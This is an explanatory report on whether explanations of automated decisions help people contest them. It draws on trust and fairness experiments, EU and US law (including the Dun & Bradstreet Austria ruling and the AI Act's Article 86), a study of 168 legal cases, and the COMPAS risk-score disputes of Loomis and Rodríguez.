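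In another experiment, the researchers gave participants unexpected extra questions. They told some participants that they had been singled out for more work without more pay. Even this reason satisfied people more than no reason did. INSEAD Knowledge concedes that the findings might offer less forthcoming firms a "transparency workaround".

### Explanations that contain no information

In the classic study of empty reasons, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked 120 people at a library photocopier to let someone go ahead of them. When that person had only a few pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed without hearing a reason, 94 per cent agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier.

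Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with software. Thirty people used a mock diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The median rating of trust in the algorithm and its recommendations was 3 out of 5 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four people in each group that saw explanations chose it, compared with nobody in the group that saw none. The groups were too small for firm conclusions, and all the participants had a background in IT.

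Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a larger test with 189 people, who were learning the best age to start claiming a Social Security pension in the United States. A useful explanation pointed out, for example, that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger monthly payments. An empty one said that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run, which participants already knew from seeing the right answer. On a later test without help, the average error was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. Yet the two groups that saw explanations were equally satisfied with the AI, so a company could not have used a satisfaction survey to tell which explanations worked.

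*Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* reports that merely knowing an explanation is available can give consumers a false sense of understanding and lead them to rely on an algorithm without good reason.

Empty or poor explanations can also make people trust or follow an AI less. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed an AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. The Center for Financial Inclusion's *Understanding the Decision* describes ten borrowers who had received an explanation from a lender. Six were dissatisfied with how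 the lender had communicated, and some had heard little more than "Your credit limit is zero."

The size of the loss may explain some of these differences. As Shymanski and colleagues note, Langer's team found that people accept poorer excuses for smaller inconveniences. A blocked $164 purchase is a small inconvenience compared with a refused mortgage, so someone like Aisha may be less likely to accept an empty reason.

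### Which reasons make a decision feel fair?

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, surveyed 4,250 people in Germany for the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods. Each person read three official decisions, about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and a master's degree. Some people read that a human had made the decisions, and others that a computer had. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with a decision that came without reasons:

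| Reason, as worded in the daycare letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The office followed the "applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general rule for allocating places | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The rule, and the fact that the chosen centres were full | +0.82 | +1.22 |
| The rule, and the fact that choosing centres further away could have led to an offer | +0.74 | +1.10 |

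Participants rated human decisions as fairer overall than automated ones. Specific reasons reduced the difference from about 0.5 points to about 0.2. Even the reference to regulations, which contained no information about the case, raised the ratings of automated decisions. An earlier study that Shymanski and colleagues cite found that empty explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them.

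Participants gave more credit for specific reasons than for empty ones, which is encouraging, but they could not check whether the reasons were true. A real mother could call the daycare centre and ask whether it was full. The participants could judge only how the letter sounded, so they would have given the same ratings even if the centre had three empty places.

People also find it hard to recognise a weak explanation when it is the only one they have. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared four styles of explanation for decisions such as loan refusals and car insurance prices: the influence of each factor, a change that would have altered the result, a similar past customer, and statistics for groups the person belonged to. Among 325 people who each saw one style or no explanation, the style made little difference to how just they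 thought the decisions were. Another 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same case and rated the comparison with a past customer worst. The gap was most consistent against the style that showed what change would have altered the result. A loan applicant usually gets one letter, with a reason chosen by the lender, and so has no other explanation to compare it with.

Binns and colleagues also interviewed 19 people. One approved of a loan refusal because the explanation included how much more income the applicant would have needed. This person said the right thing to do was to "reject him, but give him alternatives". Advice on how to qualify made the refusal seem fair to this person, although it did not show that the lender had the correct figure for the applicant's income.

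A right to appeal can improve the impression further. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people about Kim, an invented applicant whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. The researchers varied whether Kim received an explanation, whether an employee checked uncertain cases, and whether Kim could appeal. They measured each effect by partial eta squared,

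$$\eta_p^2=\frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}}+SS_{\text{error}}}$$

where SS_effect is the variation in ratings due to the factor and SS_error is the variation that none of the factors explains. Explanations had an effect of 0.22 on how fair people thought the information was, and the right to appeal had an effect of 0.14 on how fair they thought the procedure was. The employee's checks had no detectable effect.

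People's views of the procedure predicted their ratings of overall fairness more strongly than their views of the information did. Each additional point for the procedure went with a 0.87-point increase in the overall rating, compared with 0.27 for the information. Even so, people did not think an appeal gave Kim much of a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice at an average of −1.84 without an appeal and −0.65 with the better-rated kind of appeal, in which a new person reviewed the case.

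In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) ran nine surveys about companies' decisions and found a similar result. Notices about the algorithm did not generally make its decisions seem more legitimate, but an appeals process did when the outcome was bad. Most of this gain in perceived legitimacy disappeared when people learned that the algorithm used arbitrary or morally dubious factors, such as the day of the week or a person's race. A company could therefore keep the gain by not mentioning such factors.

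No one in these studies used an appeals process, so a process that rejected every appeal would have received the same ratings. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a right to contest adds legitimacy only if the second look is "more than theatrical". Participants who only read that an appeal exists cannot tell whether it meets that standard.

### When is acceptance a fault?

The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they have had a say and the authority has treated them neutrally and with respect. This acceptance is useful when the decision is right, because the applicant avoids a pointless appeal and staff have more time for other cases. But it is harmful when an explanation reassures someone who would otherwise have got a wrong decision reversed.

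The total number of appeals cannot show which has happened. Let w be the share of refusals that are wrong, a_w the share of wrong refusals that people appeal against, and a_r the same share for right refusals. The overall appeal rate is

$$A=w\,a_w+(1-w)\,a_r$$

so A can fall because either a_w or a_r falls. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and its reviewers reverse three quarters of the wrong refusals that reach them:

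| | Appeals against wrong refusals | Appeals against right refusals | All appeals | Wrong refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 180 | 240 | 45 |
| Informative explanation | 80 | 120 | 200 | 60 |
| Soothing explanation | 20 | 180 | 200 | 15 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by 40, but one increases the number of corrections by a third and the other cuts it by two thirds. A lender that counted only appeals would think the explanations equally good.

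The blocked purchases could fit either pattern. The added sentence was the same for every customer, so it could not help anyone tell whether their refusal was wrong. Customers who knew they had enough money may still have complained, in which case the sentence mostly discouraged those with no grounds to complain. Neither the article nor the paper's abstract reports how many refusals were correct. The platform could probably have checked many of them against customers' balances.

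Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, found that explanations increased public acceptance of algorithms mainly by improving attitudes towards them, with changes in belief playing a secondary role. But explanations can also prompt people to challenge a decision. A 52-year-old woman told the Center for Financial Inclusion that a lender had refused her because she had repaid late while seriously ill in hospital. She said she would have told the lender about her illness if it had called to explain the refusal.

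### The experiment that would settle it

To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need to:

1. Collect a large number of refusals and have independent experts establish which are wrong.
2. Randomly assign each person no explanation, an empty one or a specific one, with the same instructions for appealing.
3. Count appeals separately for right and wrong refusals.
4. Have reviewers who do not know which explanation a person received decide the appeals, and record how many wrong refusals they reverse.

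The experiment would need about 390 wrong refusals in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 50 per cent in the share of wrong refusals that people appeal. If one refusal in ten is wrong, that means about 3,900 refusals per group, so the shopping platform's 16,399 blocked purchases would have been enough for four groups.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment in full. The closest attempt is *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021), which compared reactions to sexist and non-sexist decisions under several kinds of explanation. If an explanation helps people object, they should make more claims when the decisions are sexist. In the "transparent" condition, the claim rate was 39 per cent for non-sexist decisions and 55 per cent for sexist ones. Among the technical methods, only explanations based on Shapley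 values made people react significantly more negatively to sexist decisions. Counterfactual explanations did worst, with no significant difference between sexist and non-sexist decisions in perceived fairness, trust, negative comments or claims.

Counterfactuals can still expose discrimination, since Kenji could use one that mentioned his race. But according to the paper, developers who choose explanations by asking users which they like tend to end up with the ones least likely to make people object when something is wrong.

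The study varied whether the decisions were sexist, but it did not test whether people notice an individual mistake, such as Leo's repaid loan, or whether their claims would succeed. Tomaino and colleagues observed real customers but did not separate correct refusals from wrong ones. To separate them in a study of real customers, a lender would have to identify its own wrong refusals, and it would then owe those applicants a reversal whether or not they had appealed.

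## What explanations does the law require, and have they let people overturn decisions?

Laws in Europe and the United States give many people a right to reasons for an automated decision. Courts and regulators have used these laws to order explanations, fine companies and forbid some credit scoring. But people who won a better explanation seldom got the original decision changed as a result.

### The €10 phone contract

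A phone company refused an Austrian woman, whom the courts call CK, a mobile contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. She tried to find out why, and the dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

CK went to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency challenged the order. It had already sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it argued that anything more was a trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency because CK could not tell from this information how it had arrived at the score.

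That ruling was final, but the agency told CK nothing more. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, and the city refused because it thought the agency had already done enough. So CK sued again in Vienna's Administrative Court.

The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's information was untrue. The score the agency had sent CK indicated very good credit, yet the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. Equal weighting could not explain both results. CK had apparently received an unfaithful explanation, and she had no way to check it.

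### What CK would need to check the score

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could verify the rest.

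Some invented figures show how this would work. Suppose the agency marks four factors from 1 (good) to 5 (bad) and averages them. CK's marks are 2, 1, 3 and 2, so her score is

$$\frac{2+1+3+2}{4}=2$$

which is good. If the agency sent the phone company a 4, it must have used a different formula or different marks. CK could use her own data and the ranges to check each mark. The other scores would guard against a false formula that happened to fit her case. If someone else with the same four marks had scored 4, the formula would be missing something.

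### What the Court of Justice required

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether an explanation must contain enough information for the person to check its accuracy. The Court of Justice replied that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result, mainly so that they can contest the decision. Even if the calculation is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used.

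Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. It also held that the agency must explain any difference the Vienna court confirmed between the score it sent her and the assessment behind the refusal.

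A company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake therefore conflicted with the GDPR.

The Court defined a good explanation by whether the person can understand it, whereas the expert had asked what CK would need to verify it. The ruling does not adopt the expert's list, but it does not stop a court from ordering disclosure of the formula as well. In *Explaining credit scores*, Langenbucher and Bauer (2025) ask whether the ruling makes scoring more transparent. There is reason to doubt it, because if the agency told CK that she would have passed with a different address, she could not test the claim. A regulator or court with access to the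 model could, so the answer depends largely on whether one of them is willing to check.

The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute itself, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The case therefore went back to the court in Vienna, more than five years after CK had won a final ruling. The case concerned only the explanation, and the phone company was not a party to it.

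### Which decisions the GDPR covers

CK relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to a copy of their personal data and, for automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The right to this information covers the decisions that Article 22 restricts, which are those based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

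*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has at least the right to demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because Article 22 does not apply if an employee plays a meaningful part in the decision. European regulators have said that a token review does not count, but an employee can study a case sincerely and still follow the AI's wrong advice, as participants did in many experiments on over-reliance. The applicant then loses the protection of Article 22 even though the reviewer did not catch the mistake.

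The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply to a credit agency even when the lender makes the final decision.

However, people cannot demand an explanation of a score before it has affected them. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, ruled that there must have been an automated decision with a significant effect, and that possible harm is not enough. Someone planning to apply for a mortgage could ask to see their data, but could ask for the logic behind the score only after a refusal.

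People can request a copy of their data even when a human made the decision. Someone in Leo's position could use it to find the repaid car loan and demand that the lender correct the record, but he would still have to get the lender to reconsider his application.

#### Changes to the rules

EU lawmakers are negotiating changes to the GDPR. Regulators have read Article 22 as a ban that applies automatically, not a right that each person must invoke, and Rijo reports that the European Commission has tried to change this reading. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that national governments agreed on their negotiating position for the wider package in October 2026. They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

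Britain has already relaxed its version. Since February 2026 it has allowed companies to make significant automated decisions as long as they provide safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. California is instead adding rules on automated decisions, which apply from January 2027.

### What people have won under the GDPR

In separate proceedings in May 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling in CK's case to a credit agency that had denied making automated decisions. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the agency had also claimed to have no specific scores for the person who complained. During the case it emerged that the agency had sent other companies scores indicating very good creditworthiness in 2016 and 2018. The person had complained in December 2018, and the court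 gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

An energy supplier's automated system refused another Austrian a contract, relying on an automated score from the credit agency KSV1870. The privacy group noyb (2025), which represented him, reports that the data protection authority found the score unlawful, banned the agency from scoring him this way again without his consent, and ordered an explanation. But datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* adds that the authority accepted the supplier's automated refusal as necessary for a contract, even though it was based on the unlawful score, and reprimanded the supplier only for its lack of transparency. The authority's decision was not final, and noyb expected the companies to appeal.

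PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the court found violations of individual rights and said the regulator had to act, but left the choice of remedy to the regulator.

The largest penalty was against the ride-hailing company Uber. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the company's systems suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. After 171 French drivers complained, the Dutch data protection authority investigated Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber had not properly informed drivers or given them adequate human review. Uber said it would appeal, and the fine does not by itself restore any driver's account.

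### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers some decisions that Article 22 misses. Its Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems, including those for credit scoring, even if an employee makes the final choice. As Sovrano and colleagues explain, the organisation must give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Aisha could therefore ask for an explanation even if a loan officer had considered the model's score and then refused her. But Article 86 does not itself entitle her to a review.

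Article 86 gives applicants no general right to the more detailed information that developers of high-risk systems must provide to others. Developers must prepare technical documentation on a system's design, logic and performance, and must give organisations that use the system instructions on its limits and how to interpret its output.

Sovrano and colleagues also rated explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties needed to meet the Act's duties. They gave SHAP a 5 and LIME a 2 both for avoiding irrelevant features and for not missing relevant ones. The counterfactual tool DiCE got a 1 for stability, meaning that a small change to the case can produce a very different explanation. The scores are expert judgments based on earlier literature, and the researchers warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance.

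#### When does the right start?

Amendments to the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

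It is unclear whether Article 86 has also been delayed. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On that reading, the right to an explanation could have started on the original date, 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Chapter III, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the whole legal framework for high-risk systems as postponed. A lender could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. Until a court or regulator settles this, applicants are safer relying on the GDPR where it applies.

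### American credit notices

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them, whether a person or a program made the decision. The lender can name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also lets the applicant get a free copy and dispute errors in it.

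These rules would help Leo more than Aisha if they lived in the United States. Leo could find the repaid car loan in his credit report and dispute it. Aisha might learn that her debt-to-income ratio was too high, but her credit report would not show how the bank had calculated it, because credit reports do not normally include income. *Beyond Explanation* also objects that an applicant in this position cannot confirm the ratio, find out whether correcting a disputed debt would change the decision, or compare their treatment with that of similar applicants.

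*Beyond Explanation* reports about 8 million credit report disputes a year among the 200 million Americans with active credit. It does not report how many led to a different lending decision, and a lender can still refuse the loan after a report is corrected.

| | Decisions covered | What the person can get | How they can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement (for the copy of data, any decision) | A copy of their data and an account of the procedure actually applied | Human intervention and a right to contest, under the contract and consent exceptions |
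| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on listed high-risk AI, even if a person decides | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No separate right to a review |
| US credit rules | Credit refusals by people or software | Specific reasons, and the credit report if the lender used one | A dispute over errors in the report |

### Five ways a challenge can fail

Matthew Stewart, who wrote *Beyond Explanation*, argues that most rules on explanations deal with only one obstacle, which is that people do not know why a decision went against them. Stewart distinguishes five kinds of failure:

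1. **Opacity.** The person receives no reason.
2. **Explanation without evidence.** They receive a reason, such as "insufficient credit history", but cannot check it.
3. **Evidence without a forum.** They can show what went wrong but have nowhere to take the complaint.
4. **A forum without standards.** They can appeal, but the reviewers have no clear criteria and can decide as they like.
5. **Standards without remedies.** They win, but nothing changes, as when a credit bureau admits an error and leaves it on file.

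CK faced more than one of these obstacles. She first received an explanation she could not check. Then she won a final ruling, but the city would not enforce it. A clearer explanation would have solved only the first problem.

### What happened in 168 cases

Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, mostly American, and recorded whether the people challenging the system obtained evidence about it. Full access meant that they had the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases to test it. Partial access could mean seeing only the outputs or patterns in them. The results were:

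| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Of the 109 resolved cases with some access, 101 succeeded, compared with only one of the 11 without any. The one success concerned unemployment benefits in California, where the state reversed mass account lockouts after public and political pressure. The failures included *State v. Loomis*, in which a defendant challenged his risk score.

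All six cases that failed with full access were against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, an American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Evidence about the algorithm could not help the claimants because the law barred their claims.

Stewart also checked whether better explanations went with better results. A detailed explanation gave specific factors with their weights, thresholds or contributions, while a general one only named categories of factor. The number of resolved cases that succeeded was:

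| Explanation received | With access to evidence | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| General | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

People who had evidence did as well with no explanation as with a detailed one. Four people or groups had a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost. This fits the argument that explanations cannot replace evidence, but four cases are far too few to prove it.

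### How much can these figures show?

Stewart does not claim that access to evidence caused the successes. Lawyers often turn down cases they cannot prove, and people may drop a claim if the evidence shows no wrongdoing. A judge may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Companies may settle when they expect damaging evidence to come out. Each of these factors could widen the gap between the two groups even if access made little difference to the merits.

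Stewart's classification of access adds to the problem. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50, and no access if they could only say that the system was biased. The measure of access therefore partly reflects the strength of the claim, so it is unsurprising that cases with access did better.

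Stewart did all the coding alone. Two weeks later, Stewart coded 50 of the cases again and reached the same answer about access in 47, which shows consistency but not that another researcher would have agreed. Several of the published totals also conflict. For example, Stewart identifies lack of access to evidence as the main obstacle in 126 cases, but only 116 cases had partial or no access, so at least ten of the 126 must have had full access according to the main results.

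The paper's appendix lists 38 cases without access, not 28, and 14 of these had been resolved, not 11. In the appendix, one of the 14 succeeded, compared with 94 of the 101 resolved cases with access. The errors make the exact percentages unreliable but don't change the overall contrast.

The ongoing cases alone could not reverse the difference either. If all 17 ongoing cases without access succeeded and all 31 with access failed, the totals in the main results would give success rates of 64 per cent without access (18 out of 28) and 72 per cent with access (101 out of 140). Selection could easily explain this much smaller difference.

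A more basic limit is that "success" could mean a judgment, a court order, a formal finding by a regulator, or a settlement of at least $50,000, and often did not involve overturning a decision. The list includes regulators' cases against companies that made false claims about their AI products. CK's case counts as a success with full access to evidence, although the Court of Justice had only clarified what the agency must explain and sent the dispute back to Vienna. The figures are therefore evidence about who wins something in algorithm cases, but they cannot show how often people get a wrong decision changed.

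Their practical point is still plausible, because someone who cannot examine the data or test the system will struggle to prove an error. Stewart proposes a right to query the system without having to sue first.

### The home-care algorithm in Arkansas

A dispute over home care in Arkansas shows what examining a system can add to an explanation. In 2016 the state replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm to decide how many hours of care disabled people received under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Many people lost hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

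Legal Aid of Arkansas, which provides free lawyers, sued the state. Two errors emerged as the lawyers examined how the algorithm worked. The software company had installed a version that did not properly account for diabetes. The program also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

A faithful explanation might not have revealed either error. If a letter had correctly listed a patient's conditions and the care category the program assigned, the patient could have confirmed every condition without learning that the program was supposed to assign a different category. To find that out, someone had to compare the installed program with its intended rules.

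In 2018 a judge ordered the state to stop using the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting it, not because of the errors. *Beyond Explanation* lists the case as a success with full access to evidence and records that the system was changed. The order also protected patients who had not sued, including people who would never have suspected an error in the software.

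## Can defendants and prisoners challenge a risk score or an AI match?

The lawyers in Arkansas found the errors in the home-care program because they could examine how it worked. American defendants and prisoners often can't examine the software that scores their risk of reoffending or picks out their face from a police database, because the companies that sell it treat its workings as trade secrets. Some can still show that a fact in their file is wrong, but it is much harder to show that the mistake changed the result, and even harder to get anyone to fix it.

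### How a risk score reaches a judge

COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, designed it to help corrections staff plan supervision and treatment, but judges and parole boards also use its scores. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that COMPAS uses 137 items from a questionnaire. Some are facts, such as the number of past arrests, and others are closer to opinions, such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage.

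COMPAS turns the answers into a raw score, then into a whole number from 1 to 10 that ranks the person against others. In Wisconsin, a bar chart shows three risks: offending before trial (which matters for bail), committing any new crime, and committing a violent one. Staff attach the chart to the report that a judge reads before sentencing. The defendant sees the same chart and some of the answers behind it, but not how much each answer counted.

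### Eric Loomis's sentence

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin recounts that prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, rated him high on all three of its risk measures. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and his risk scores. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

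Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but he could not check the score because Northpointe kept its method secret. He also argued that COMPAS describes groups, although a sentence must fit the individual, and that it improperly takes sex into account.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. It accepted that Loomis could not see how COMPAS weighed his answers. But he had a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 arrests, and could have pointed out any mistakes. He could also have argued that other evidence showed the score was wrong. This would help someone whose file contains a false arrest, but not someone whose accurate file produces a wrong score because of a fault in the formula.

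Because the workings of COMPAS were secret, Loomis and the state disputed how it used sex. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court allowed the use of sex because it makes the predictions more accurate, but did not establish which account was true.

The court also relied on the trial judge's later statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and concluded that the judge had given the score "little or no weight". The judge's statement was itself an after-the-fact explanation. At sentencing, the judge had listed the risk tools among the reasons for ruling out probation. A defendant who proves a score wrong may gain nothing if the judge can say afterwards that it made no difference.

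The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the decisive factor in whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must list these limits and warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has used trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores
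- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked its accuracy in Wisconsin
- Northpointe developed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing

### Would a warning change the decision?

Loomis's own sentencing gives some reason to doubt that warnings affect judges' decisions. The report on him already cautioned that risk scores are not intended to determine whether an offender goes to prison, yet the judge cited the risk tools when ruling out probation. One case can't show how judges generally respond. But the required warnings also apply to every COMPAS score, so a judge who takes them seriously has a reason to give all scores less weight but no way to tell which ones are wrong.

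Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a similar kind of warning on 48 Americans who were not legal professionals. Participants decided whether to grant parole, using profiles adapted from real COMPAS data. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI's advice, and some with advice and a chart showing how biased the AI was between ethnic groups. The advice and charts were simulated, with advice that was right half the time and bias figures that were randomly generated.

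| | Alone | AI advice | AI advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Gap in accuracy between black and white candidates (percentage points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues report that people who saw the bias charts made significantly fairer decisions than they did alone, by most measures. The charts did not significantly reduce how often people followed the AI, and they made the system significantly harder to use. The paper's abstract describes the gain in fairness over plain advice as marginal, but its conclusion describes it as significant.

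Even the gain over unaided judgment may not be real, because participants made four times as many decisions with the charts as they did alone. The researchers measured each person's gap without regard to which group it favoured, so chance errors add to the gap instead of cancelling out, and they add more when there are fewer decisions. For someone who treats both groups alike, the average gap due to luck is about

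$$\sqrt{\frac{4p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

where p is the share of decisions the person gets right and n is the number of decisions about each group. With p = 0.6, that gives gaps of roughly 28, 20 and 14 points for the three conditions, slightly more than the gaps in the table. Luck could therefore explain the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not distort the results, but this calculation suggests that they did.

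### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Glenn Rodríguez found a specific mistake in his own COMPAS assessment. Rebecca Wexler, then a lawyer with the Legal Aid Society in New York City, tells his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). Police arrested Rodríguez at 16 over a robbery in which a car dealership employee died. Twenty-six years later, he had not broken a prison rule in a decade and had spent years training service dogs for wounded veterans. In July 2016 the parole board denied him parole, partly because of his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

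The mistake was in question 19, where an evaluator has to judge whether the prisoner has "notable disciplinary issues". The evaluator had ticked "yes". Rodríguez's record showed that the answer should have been "no", but it didn't show that the answer had affected his score. COMPAS also counted his official disciplinary record separately, so question 19 might have had almost no effect.

A formula that Northpointe published for another COMPAS score, the risk of violent crime, shows why he could not work this out. With a separate label for each weight, the formula that Rudin and colleagues quote is

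$$\text{raw score}=-w_1A-w_2F+w_3V+w_4E+w_5N$$

Here A is the person's age and F is their age at first arrest. V is a sub-score for past violence, E for work and education, and N for failures to comply with supervision. Northpointe did not publish the weights, w₁ to w₅. If a wrong answer adds 2 to N, it adds 2w₅ to the raw score. That could be enough to move someone from 1 to 8 on the final scale, or too little to move them at all.

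Rodríguez solved the problem by looking at other prisoners' assessments. He found a man whose answers matched his own except on question 19. Staff then reassessed another prisoner, whose score fell from 8 to 1 when they changed only that answer from "yes" to "no". The Vienna court's expert wanted the same kind of evidence for CK, other people's scores to compare with hers. Northpointe could have spared Rodríguez this work by giving him a counterfactual explanation, which would have stated his score if the answer had been "no". Anyone able to run COMPAS could have found that score by changing the one answer.

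In September 2016 the staff member responsible for his assessment agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody produced a new score, even after he filed a formal complaint. Wexler's shorter New York Times article, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), states that the prisoner could not persuade anyone to correct the error. The fuller account is worse for the prison, because the staff member agreed with him and the score still didn't change.

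He went back to the parole board in January 2017 with the old score, and this time the board released him. One commissioner pointed out how young he had been at the time of the crime.

Rodríguez got out because the board was free to release him despite his score. The same freedom can hurt prisoners with good scores. Heller, Green and colleagues (2021) found in *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* that New York's board denied parole to some people despite their low COMPAS scores. Prisoners can still use a low score as an argument. In the New York State Board of Parole's *Administrative Appeal Decision* (2021), another man won a reversal after arguing that the board had ignored or departed from COMPAS, although that may not be why he won.

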